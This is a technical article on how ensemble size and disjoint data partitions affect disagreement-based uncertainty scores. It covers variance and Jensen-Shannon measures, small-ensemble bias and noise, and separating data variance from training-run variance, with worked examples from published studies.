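# How ensemble size and disjoint data partitions affect disagreement-based uncertainty estimates

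## How disagreement between models becomes an uncertainty score

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, called members, that all answer the same question. The older reason for building one is accuracy, since averaging several predictions cancels part of the error in each. A second reason is to estimate uncertainty with a disagreement score, which measures how much the members' predictions differ on one input. Suppose five models each estimate the probability that a skin lesion in a photograph is cancerous. If all five estimates are near 0.9, the training data are apparently sufficient to determine the answer. If the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, the data are not sufficient, and a doctor should look at the lesion. People use disagreement scores to select answers that a human should check and, more recently, to detect statements that a language model has made up.

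Much of the current practice goes back to a method from DeepMind, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several neural networks independently, five by default, and averaging their output probabilities. The networks together are called a deep ensemble. Each network must give a probability for every possible answer and be trained with a proper scoring rule, a measure that rewards a model most when its stated probabilities match the real ones. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is one such rule. Every network trains on the whole dataset. The networks differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Resampling the data for each network, a classical technique called bagging,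 gave worse results in the paper's experiments.

Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds can indicate missing knowledge. The usual explanation is that a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the success of deep ensembles to runs from different seeds ending in separate regions of good solutions, with regions of poor ones between them. These solutions must give similar answers near the training examples, because training penalised errors there, but they can differ far from the examples. In a small test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, networks learned a curve from twenty noisy points, and combining several networks improved the uncertainty estimate most at inputs far from those points.

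Disagreement between ensemble members means that training did not determine the answer, but agreement does not reliably mean that the answer is correct, because the members may all make the same mistake.

### Missing knowledge and chance

Uncertainty about an answer can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. A model that has seen a million tosses of a fair coin still gives heads a probability of 0.5, and a million more will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A model that has seen only two tosses of a bent coin has mostly epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) says that high epistemic uncertainty suggests collecting more examples of the same sort. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, more such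 examples will not help, and richer information about each example is needed instead.

A single model's output of 0.5 doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from a question that training did not settle. In an ensemble of ten, if every member outputs 0.5, that suggests chance, while a split between five outputs of 0.95 and five of 0.05 suggests that training did not settle the question. Language models have a similar problem. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) illustrates it with two models that confidently give different wrong answers to a factual question. Each model gives much the same answer when asked again, so its own variability is low, and only comparing the two models reveals the problem.

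Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on which models and input features one allows. The outcome of a coin toss is random for a model given only the coin, but much less so for one that also has a high-speed film of the throw. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents several incompatible definitions in use. One defines epistemic uncertainty as the drop in a model's uncertainty after it has learned from unlimited new data. Disagreement between an ensemble's current members is a different quantity, though it is often called epistemic uncertainty too.

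### Putting a number on disagreement

The plainest score is the variance across members. With K members, where member k gives the answer probability p_k and the average is p̄, it is

(1/K) × Σ (p_k − p̄)²

When the task is to predict a quantity, such as a temperature, each member can output a mean and a variance. The total variance is then exactly the average of the members' variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of the members' means, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

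Vote disagreement uses only each member's most probable answer, which counts as its vote. It is the share of member pairs whose votes differ. Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread over the possible answers. Both measures work when a model returns only a final answer, but they count an answer with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with a probability of 0.99.

Most recent work on classifiers and language models uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It rests on entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

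H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1, and largest when all answers are equally likely. The score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies:

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/K) × Σ H(p_k)

The first term represents total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual members, which is usually treated as aleatoric. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty due to differences between members.

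If three ensemble members give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct, their averaged prediction is 0.6, which has a binary entropy of 0.673 nats.

| | Probability | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.184 |
| Mean of the three | 0.6 | 0.536 | 0.137 |

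The Jensen-Shannon score is 0.673 − 0.536, or about 0.137 nats. The last column shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between each member and the average. The mean of these divergences always equals the Jensen-Shannon score. The variance across the three members is 0.06. Two of the three pairs vote differently, so vote disagreement is 0.67. If all three members had given 0.6, the total entropy would still be 0.673 nats, but all these disagreement scores would be zero.

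The quantity is also commonly called mutual information, because it equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer from learning which member is right, or BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) chose which example to label next by looking for inputs on which the plausible settings of a model disagree most about the outcome. These settings form a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all the weights a model could have, given the data. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so a handful of trained members takes its place. Some work instead averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over pairs of members, which gives a different number. The pairwise formula that Gillis and Trappenberg list, which also counts each member paired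 with itself, gives 0.070 nats here.

Ensembles with the same variance can have different Jensen-Shannon divergences. Members that predict 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as members that predict 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, but the divergence is about 0.013 nats for the first group and 0.028 for the second. Jain and Bates explain that when the dataset is large and the model family contains the truth, mutual information for a yes-or-no question is roughly the variance of the prediction divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when p is close to 0 or 1. For the three members in the table, the approximation gives 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.137.

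In a language model, the possible answers are tokens (words or word pieces), and each position in the output has its own uncertainty score. Judging a whole response requires combining these token scores into one.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. If the plausible models are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, the usual picture of knowing nothing, mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models predict "certainly yes" and half "certainly no", although such a learner has already ruled out everything in between. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that BALD also misses whatever the members have all failed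 to learn, because this is counted in their average entropy, which the formula subtracts as aleatoric. They mostly work with a related score, geometric spread, and call the part of epistemic uncertainty that disagreement can detect "visible". A disagreement score is best taken as an estimate of that visible part.

### Which examples each member sees

Members can differ in their data as well as their seeds. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, describe such an ensemble as S × M. S is the number of partitions, meaning parts of the training data that share no examples, and M is the number of members trained on each. The total number of members, the pool size K, is S times M. With 9,000 examples and nine members, three possible layouts are:

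- 1 × 9: examples 1–9,000 → members 1 to 9.
- 3 × 3: examples 1–3,000 → members 1, 2 and 3; examples 3,001–6,000 → members 4, 5 and 6; examples 6,001–9,000 → members 7, 8 and 9.
- 9 × 1: examples 1–1,000 → member 1; examples 1,001–2,000 → member 2; and so on, up to examples 8,001–9,000 → member 9.

The nine members of 1 × 9 differ only in their seeds, so their disagreement reflects training-run variance, which is how much a prediction changes between runs on the same data. In 9 × 1 each member also has its own examples, which adds data variance, or how much a prediction would change if the model had trained on another sample. A 3 × 3 layout allows comparisons both within a partition and between partitions. But using more partitions leaves each member with fewer examples, and a member of 9 × 1 learns from only a ninth of the data.

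The "1" in 1 × 3 can mean that all members share the entire dataset, as in the layout above, or that they share one part of a divided dataset. Park and colleagues use it in the second sense. They trained three models on each of three partitions, and their 1 × 3 ensemble consists of the three models from one partition. Going from 1 × 3 to 3 × 3 in their experiment therefore adds both members and data, while each member is still trained on the same amount of data.

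Disjoint partitions are easy to confuse with two older ways of varying the data, bootstrap sampling and cross-validation. A bootstrap sample draws as many examples as the dataset holds, at random and with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others never. For a large dataset, the chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Cross-validation cuts the data into equal folds and trains each member on all but one of them. Disjoint partitioning makes the same cut but trains each member on only one part. With five members, the training sets overlap as follows:

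| How members get their data | Share of the dataset one member sees | Share of those examples that a second member also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, different seeds | 100% | 100% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 80% | 75% |
| Bootstrap samples | about 63% | about 63% |
| Five disjoint partitions | 20% | 0% |

Jain and Bates use a variant of the bootstrap that gives every example a random weight and drops none, because they suspect neural networks perform worse when whole examples are left out.

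Published work often mixes up these categories. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 studies that used ensembles for uncertainty when outlining organs or tumours in medical images. Ten reported a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used cross-validation models, which a popular software package produces by default. A reader of those seven papers would attribute the disagreement to seeds alone, when part of it came from the examples left out of each member's training data.

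### What makes a score reliable

"Reliable" covers at least four properties, and each has its own measure.

The first way to judge a score is by its closeness to a reference value. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between score and reference across inputs, so lower is better. The reference is the weak point, because nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of an input. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) constructs a reference by simulation. It draws 20 datasets from a controlled process, trains 10 networks with different seeds on each, and takes the variance over all 200 networks. For real data, where new datasets can't be drawn, it uses disjoint partitions instead. Park and colleagues add random noise to the weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters to make three variants, and treat the uncertainty among them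 as the truth that smaller models should reproduce. A low RMSE in that experiment means agreement with the noisy variants, but not necessarily with the true epistemic uncertainty.

How uncertainty scores rank the inputs often matters more than the scores' exact values. For example, a hospital that can double-check fifty scans a day needs to know which fifty are the most uncertain. Spearman correlation measures how well the ranking matches a reference by correlating the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the reference values. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

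Testing how well a score finds errors requires a record of which answers were wrong, but no reference value for uncertainty. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error groups answers by the model's stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. Computing it for a disagreement score requires first converting the score into a probability, which Park and colleagues do by fitting a logistic curve on separate data. Success at finding errors is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty in particular. Jiménez and colleagues point out that deciding when to withhold an answer benefits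 from total uncertainty, which includes chance.

Stability is how little an uncertainty score changes when we rebuild the ensemble using the same procedure but new random seeds and, for a partitioned ensemble, a new random split of the data. We can report the standard deviation of each input's score across several rebuilds, or the rank correlation of the scores between rebuilds.

An ensemble can rank inputs correctly while misjudging the size of their uncertainty, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose three inputs have reference values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. One ensemble gives scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, half the reference values. Its ranking is perfect, and its RMSE is 0.108. Another gives 0.12, 0.22 and 0.21. Its RMSE is only 0.054, but it swaps the last two inputs, so its Spearman correlation is 0.5. The second ensemble is better for estimating the size of the uncertainty, but the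 first is better for the hospital because it ranks the inputs correctly. Doubling the first ensemble's scores would reduce its RMSE to zero without changing its ranking or AUROC, since, as Jain and Bates note, tasks of that kind depend only on order.

The language-model experiment had a similar result. Its uncertainty estimate combines the disagreement among small models with a term for how far their average lies from the large model. When Park and colleagues trained the small models on separate partitions instead of giving each the full data and a different noisy starting point, RMSE fell from 0.317 to 0.204, while Spearman correlation barely changed, from 0.916 to 0.917. They also tested the scores on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Compared with small models that had no such training, the partitioned ones had a lower calibration error (0.058 against 0.076) and practically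 the same AUROC (0.784 against 0.785). The training mostly corrected the scale of the scores and barely changed their ranking.

How data is assigned to models can also help with one purpose and hurt another. Kirscher and colleagues compared five cross-validation models with five full-data models on three collections of medical images. The full-data ensembles were better calibrated, and their disagreement identified failed cases somewhat better. On two of the three collections, though, the uncertainty maps from cross-validation slightly better matched the areas where human experts had disagreed.

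Stability is the easiest of the four to misread, because a score can be stable and still miss errors. If all the members make the same mistake every time the ensemble is rebuilt, the disagreement score is zero each time.

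## How the number of members affects noise and bias in the score

An ensemble's disagreement score depends partly on which models are in it. If a team trains five networks with seeds 1 to 5 and another five with seeds 6 to 10, the two groups will give different scores for the same input, even though the data and training procedure are the same. The standard analysis treats each member as an independent draw from one training procedure. If the procedure were run an unlimited number of times, the resulting models' predictions for one input would have a mean μ and a variance σ². An ensemble of K members can only estimate σ². Small ensembles underestimate it on average, and their estimates vary a lot from one ensemble to the next.

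### Why small ensembles score too low

The variance formula measures how far the members lie from their own mean p̄, because nobody knows μ. The sum of squared distances is always smallest when measured from the members' own mean, so it comes out too small. An identity gives the size of the shortfall:

Σ (p_k − p̄)² = Σ (p_k − μ)² − K(p̄ − μ)²

Each member contributes σ² on average to the first term on the right, which makes Kσ². The mean of K independent draws has a variance of σ²/K, so the second term averages K × σ²/K, or σ². That leaves (K − 1)σ². Dividing by K gives the expected score:

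σ² × (K − 1)/K

The score averages 50% of σ² with two members, 80% with five, and 90% with ten. Multiplying the score by K/(K − 1), which is the same as dividing the sum of squares by K − 1 instead of K, removes the bias exactly for any distribution of predictions.

Comparing members in pairs gives the same factor. The uncorrected variance is half the average squared difference between the predictions of two randomly chosen members, where the same member can be chosen twice. K of the K² possible pairs match a member with itself and so have a difference of zero, and the correction excludes them. Vote disagreement counts only pairs of different members, so it needs no correction.

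Researchers use both versions of the variance. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of methods for simulating atoms and molecules, divides by K − 1. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks to outline brain tumours and divided by K, so its scores are on average a third below σ². This leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a fourth network would have raised the average score by an eighth because of the divisor alone. The study used only three networks because each training run took about 29 hours.

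Having few members per group can also bias an estimate upwards if it compares group averages. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) used five runs of each climate model. The variance of a five-run average includes a fifth of the run-to-run variance, which makes the models look more different than they are. Subtracting this contribution reduced the estimated uncertainty between models but did not change the study's qualitative conclusions. Averages over the members of each partition in an S × M ensemble need the same correction.

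### Jensen-Shannon divergence and its ceiling

In the Jensen-Shannon score, the average of the members' own entropies has no bias, but the entropy of the averaged prediction does. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy curve bends downwards with a second derivative of −1/(p(1 − p)). Since p̄ scatters around μ with variance σ²/K, a second-order expansion gives

average of H(p̄) ≈ H(μ) − σ²/(2Kμ(1 − μ))

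An unlimited ensemble would have a score of about σ²/(2μ(1 − μ)). The expected score with K members is therefore about

σ²/(2μ(1 − μ)) × (1 − 1/K)

The factor is again (K − 1)/K. With more than two possible answers, σ²/(μ(1 − μ)) becomes the sum over answers of each answer's variance divided by its mean probability, and the factor stays the same. Unlike the variance result, this one is only a leading-order approximation. It works when the members' predictions are close together and becomes too optimistic when they are far apart.

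With K equally likely members, the score can't exceed ln K nats, because it equals the information that the answer gives about which member produced it. This limit is 0.69 nats for two members, 1.10 for three, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. The score also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so the limit for a yes-or-no question is 0.69 nats however many members there are. The ln K limit therefore matters only when there are more possible answers than members, as is normal for a language model, which has many thousands of possible tokens.

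The same limit applies when the answer is a quantity. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023) estimates the score from the distances D between members' predicted distributions:

−(1/K) × Σ_i ln[(1/K) × Σ_j exp(−D_ij)]

If no two members' distributions overlap, the distance between any two different members is very large, and the distance from each member to itself is zero. The inner sum is then 1, and the whole expression equals ln K. Moving the members further apart no longer changes the score.

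Wimmer and colleagues calculated the scores for every possible choice of five members from ensembles of ten, which provides a test of these results. The factor (K − 1)/K predicts that five members will score 11% lower than ten. For networks trained from different seeds on varying amounts of two standard image datasets, the scores were 13% to 17% lower. The prediction was almost exact for handwritten digits shrunk to 5% of their normal resolution, where the members barely disagreed.

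The gap was larger for a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and then draws members from a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. With 1% of the handwritten digits as training data, the average score was 0.583 with five members and 0.766 with ten, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for ten possible digits. Five members can score at most 0.70. Each member was almost certain of its own answer. If every member had picked a digit at random with full confidence, the expected scores would be 0.586 and 0.768, very close to the measured ones, and an unlimited ensemble of such members would score 1. Multiplying the ten-member score by 10/9 gives only 0.85, so the correction makes up less than half of the shortfall.

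Vote entropy has a similar bias. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) gives the standard approximation that entropy calculated from counts is too low by (m − 1)/(2K), where m is the number of possible answers and K here is the number of votes. With five votes, the bias is 0.1 nats for a yes-or-no question and 0.9 nats for a question with ten possible answers. The latter is more than half of the highest entropy that five votes can produce.

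### How noisy the score for one input is

Correcting the bias does not make a single score accurate. If the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, the sum of squares divided by σ² follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Such a distribution has a mean of K − 1 and a variance of 2(K − 1). The corrected score therefore has a mean of σ² and a variance of 2σ⁴/(K − 1). Its relative standard error, which is its typical error as a share of σ², is

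√(2/(K − 1))

| Members (K) | Average uncorrected score | Relative standard error of the corrected variance | Range of 95% of corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% of σ² | 100% | 0.03 to 3.7 times σ² |
| 5 | 80% of σ² | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 times σ² |
| 9 | 89% of σ² | 50% | 0.27 to 2.2 times σ² |
| 51 | 98% of σ² | 20% | 0.65 to 1.4 times σ² |

The relative error of the standard deviation is about half that of the variance. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give it as 35% for their ensemble of five networks, which replace slow engineering simulations. Halving the relative error of either measure takes about four times as many members.

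This matters most when a decision about one input depends on a threshold. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the corrected variance is above 0.02. A scan whose true σ² is 0.04 should go to the doctor, but its score falls below the threshold 39% of the time with three members, 26% with five, 14% with nine, and about 0.1% with 51. False alarms also occur, since the score for a scan with a true σ² of 0.01 exceeds the threshold 14% of the time with three members and 9% with five. If the hospital uses uncorrected scores, it also needs a new threshold whenever it changes the number of members.

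Because probabilities are not normally distributed, the noise can be smaller or larger than in the table. If half of all training runs give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the relative standard error with five members is 32% instead of 71%. The estimate is worse when disagreement is rare. If one training run in ten gives a different answer and the rest agree, an ensemble of five contains only agreeing runs 59% of the time, and its score is then zero. With ten members, this happens 35% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues expect ensembles of five to ten members to systematically undersample unlikely predictions.

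Noise in the variance also distorts calibration. A common method divides each squared error by the ensemble's variance, averages the results over a validation set, and uses that average as a factor for rescaling all variances. Some variances will be far too small by chance, and dividing by them inflates the average. The atomistic modeling review gives a corrected factor:

α² = −1/K + (K − 3)/(K − 1) × average of (squared error / variance)

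If σ² matches the errors, α² should be 1, but the uncorrected average would be about 2.4 with five members and 1.4 with ten. The formula needs at least four members. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (2020), which derives this type of correction from the chi-square distribution, recommends at least six where possible if the predictions go into a non-linear calculation.

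Tangsali and colleagues had to multiply their ensemble's standard deviations by 2.6 to 3.4 to match the errors. Under the normal model, the corrected formula would give about 1.8 to 2.4, so a considerable part of the ensemble's apparent overconfidence may come from having only five members. The larger multipliers are still appropriate for intervals built from those five networks, because the intervals must also allow for the noise.

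### Why averages over many inputs look stable

Researchers often report the average score over a whole test set, which can be much steadier than the scores it contains. If the noise were independent from one input to the next, averaging over 10,000 inputs would reduce a relative error of 71% to 0.7%. But the same members answer every question. If one training run went badly, that member will disagree with the others on many inputs at once, and averaging doesn't remove this effect. If r is the relative error for one input, N the number of inputs and c the average correlation of the noise between inputs, the relative error of the average is roughly

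r × √(c + (1 − c)/N)

With r at 71%, N at 10,000 and a correlation of only 0.03, the error of the average is 12%. Reducing it much further requires more members, because adding inputs hardly helps.

In the image experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, the five-member score on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, averaged 0.0585 over the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.0078 across the possible choices of five members. That standard deviation is 13% of the average, even though each score was averaged over 10,000 images. The average of the members' own entropies is consistently 0.4% too low, which suggests that the published figures include one combination entered as zero. Without that entry, the variation is about 12%. It was about 39% when the networks had only 1% of the training data. Freshly trained ensembles would probably vary more, since the choices of five share members.

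Confidence intervals that come from resampling the test set leave out the variation from training a different set of networks. Tangsali and colleagues tested whether disagreement could separate an unfamiliar type of car body from the type in the training data. Their ensemble achieved an AUROC of 0.883, with an interval from 0.832 to 0.928. The interval shows how much the result depends on which cars were in the test, but not how much it would change with another five networks. The team repeated training with three seeds for its two other methods but reported only one ensemble.

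### Experiments that varied the number of members

Wimmer and colleagues also varied the size of an ensemble from 2 to 50 members. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and groups of small neural networks on an artificial problem with two input features and four classes. The uncertainty estimates were fairly stable across sizes, though their overall level differed considerably between the two kinds of model. The researchers concluded that their findings were robust to ensemble size. This is good evidence about averages over a test set, but it shows little about individual inputs.

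A few members can be enough to rank inputs much as a larger ensemble would. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained ten networks to predict which protein binds to a piece of RNA. They then ranked the test sequences using only some of the networks and compared the result with the ranking from all ten. They repeated this with five seeds on a balanced and an imbalanced dataset. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of input pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.77 with two networks, 0.83 with three and 0.90 with five. A tau of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs were in the same order.

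These figures overstate how well the small ensembles do, because their members also belong to the full ten. Still, the result is not surprising, even with the noise in the table above. Most standard deviations in this study were below 0.01, while a few reached 0.4, and an error of 35% rarely reverses the order of two inputs whose scores differ by a factor of forty. The error matters more among inputs with similar scores, such as those near a threshold.

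Studies of error detection find similarly early gains. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), the AUROC for finding segmentation errors rose from 0.803 with two members to 0.833 with five, while computing time per prediction rose from 1.37 to 3.90 seconds. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four models generally estimated epistemic uncertainty on multiple-choice questions about as well as ten, but the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty needed more models to level off.

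Tangsali and colleagues found a similar pattern with dropout, which runs one trained network several times with random parts switched off. On a single example of airflow around a wing section, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.570 with 5 runs, 0.623 with 10, 0.645 with 20 and 0.658 with 40. Noise weakens a score's correlation with any other quantity, so the correlation with error rises as more runs reduce the noise, then levels off.

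Estimating the size of the uncertainty accurately seems to take many more members. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tested this on five datasets for atomic simulations, using three seeds for each ensemble size. The members of a shallow ensemble share all of a network except its last layer, so adding members takes less compute. The quality measure was the likelihood of the correct answers, which drops sharply when a variance is too small. On average over the three seeds, 32 members were enough for all five datasets. For barium titanate, though, single ensembles were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64 members, which an experiment with one ensemble per size could easily have missed.

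More members can also raise a score without any change in the underlying spread. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, attached several small trainable parts, called heads, to a frozen language model that judged restaurant reviews. The heads had different sizes and dropout rates. The researchers measured how well the variance between heads correlated with errors, and also the gap between the highest and lowest prediction:

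| Heads | Correlation of variance with errors | Gap between highest and lowest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.156 |
| 15 | 0.312 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 0.318 | 0.195 |

Most of the improvement in the correlation came before the sixth head, but the gap kept growing. The gap should grow even if every head comes from the same distribution, because a larger sample is more likely to contain extreme values. For normally distributed predictions, the expected gap more than doubles between 3 and 20 members. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) found that a score based partly on the range of the members' probabilities also kept rising as ensembles grew from 5 to 30 networks. Such scores are only comparable between ensembles of the same size.

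Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that five diverse heads beat fifteen with identical settings but different weights. Their ablation does not appear to test that comparison. Heads with identical settings had a correlation of only 0.087, compared with 0.287 for diverse ones, but both results appear to come from ensembles of five. The table that varies the number of heads covers only diverse ones. It also lists a correlation of 0.052 for a single head, which has no variance, so a value of 0.087 may mean very little. The heads were also trained together on a shared loss, so they are not independent draws. Still, the difference between 0.087 and 0.287 is much larger than the gain from adding fifteen more diverse heads to the first five. Changing the settings changes σ² itself, which adding heads with the same settings only estimates more precisely.

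## What members trained on the same data and on different data reveal

The factor (K − 1)/K assumes that an ensemble's members are independent draws from one training procedure. In an S × M configuration with several partitions and several members in each, members of the same partition share data, so they are not fully independent. The expected score then depends on both the number of members and how they are divided among partitions.

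### A model with two levels

For one input, write the prediction of member m of partition s as

p_sm = μ + a_s + b_sm

Here μ is the average prediction over every possible dataset of a given size and every seed. The term a_s is the same for all members trained on partition s, and its variance is the data variance, A. The term b_sm is specific to one training run, and its variance is the training-run variance, B. Suppose μ is 0.60 for the probability a lesion classifier gives a photograph. One partition contains many similar-looking cancers, which raises the average over seeds to 0.70, and one run on that partition gives 0.66. For this member, a is +0.10 and b is −0.04.

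Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) point out in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that the variation from data and the variation from seeds depend on each other in a neural network. The model allows for this. It defines b_sm as a prediction's deviation from the average over seeds within its partition, so b_sm averages zero in every partition and is uncorrelated with a_s. The variance of a single prediction is therefore exactly A + B. If training runs vary more in some partitions than in others, B is the average of the within-partition variances.

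A and B both depend on how many examples each member trains on, so a fair comparison must keep that number fixed. With 1,000 examples per member, 1 × 9 uses 1,000 examples in total, 3 × 3 uses 3,000 and 9 × 1 uses 9,000. If the examples are independent draws from one source, disjoint random parts count as independent datasets.

The pooled variance is the average squared distance of all K members from their common mean. Its expected value is the variance of one prediction minus the variance of that common mean. The common mean contains an average of S independent partition terms, with variance A/S, and an average of K independent run terms, with variance B/K. So the expected pooled variance is

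(A + B) − (A/S + B/K) = A(1 − 1/S) + B(1 − 1/K)

For nine members:

| Configuration | Share of A in the score | Share of B in the score | Expected score if A = 0.01 and B = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 9 | 0 | 8/9 | 0.018 |
| 3 × 3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.024 |
| 9 × 1 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0.027 |

All three configurations capture the same share of training-run variance but different shares of the data variance, A. Adding members on the same partitions doesn't change the share of A captured, which is still zero for 1 × 1,000 and two thirds for 3 × 300. The usual correction, multiplying by K/(K − 1), makes the 9 × 1 score an unbiased estimate of A + B, but the 3 × 3 score becomes 0.75A + B.

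The formula does not include the true answer. If μ differs from the true answer, every member is off by that difference on average, and no choice of S and M reveals the error.

### Separating the two variances

A 3 × 3 ensemble makes it possible to estimate A and B separately. Suppose its members predict:

| Partition | Predictions | Mean | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.010 |
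| 2 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The average variance within partitions is 0.010, which estimates B. The corrected variance of the three partition means is also 0.010, but it estimates A + B/3 because each mean still contains a third of the training-run variance. Subtracting B/3, or 0.0033, gives an estimate of about 0.0067 for A. The pooled variance of the nine predictions is 0.0133, which matches the formula's result for these values.

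This calculation needs at least two partitions with at least two members in each. A 1 × 9 ensemble has only one partition mean, so it can estimate only B. A 9 × 1 ensemble has no repeated runs within a partition, so it can estimate only the sum A + B. The estimate from three partitions is rough, and the subtraction can give a negative number when A is small.

Repeating one seed on different data does not isolate data variance either. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on 10,000 examples each from CIFAR-10 and counted how often their votes differed:

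| What differed between the two networks | Vote disagreement |
|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.348 |
| Data only | 0.354 |
| Initial weights only | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.302 |

Vote disagreement between two members estimates A + B if they were trained on separate data and B if they were trained on the same data, where A and B now refer to votes instead of probabilities. Taking 0.307 for B leaves about 0.04 for A, or 12% of the total. Yet networks with the same initial weights and different data disagreed as much as networks that differed in both. Changing the data apparently alters training enough that shared initial weights no longer make the networks more alike. Treating the 0.354 as pure data variance would overestimate A by a factor of more than eight.

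### Averaging inside each partition first

Instead of pooling all members, one can average the members of each partition and then compare the S averages. The expected corrected variance between the averages is A + B/M, so with three members per partition the score contains all of A but only a third of B. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the average of m networks on one dataset: its total variance over datasets and seeds is the data variance plus 1/m of the training-run variance. (They go on to combine a method for removing the training-run part with batching, which splits the data into groups.)

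In ordinary deep ensembles, the disagreement score and the averaged prediction contain different variances. Let A be the variance due to the choice of dataset and B the variance between training runs on the same dataset. With M members trained on one dataset, the averaged prediction has variance A + B/M, while the members' disagreement measures B(1 − 1/M). As M grows, the variance of the average approaches A, while the disagreement score approaches B. The score therefore measures how far one member might be from the average of all runs on that dataset, and gives little information about how far the ensemble's prediction would move with new data.

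Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied a related case in which all groups share one dataset. A is then zero, and the variance between group averages is just B/M, which vanishes as the groups grow. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. For the Jensen-Shannon score he gives an exact split:

disagreement among all members = disagreement between group averages + average disagreement within groups

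Enlarging the groups moves disagreement from the first term on the right to the second. Pooling the individual members recovers it.

In a toy experiment, Kirsch fitted a noisy sine curve from four training points. He built ten groups of small networks at each group size, doubling the size from 1 to 64 networks. Disagreement between the ten groups' average predictions fell steadily as the groups grew, even in the gaps between training points. Random forests with 1 to 64 trees behaved the same way, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

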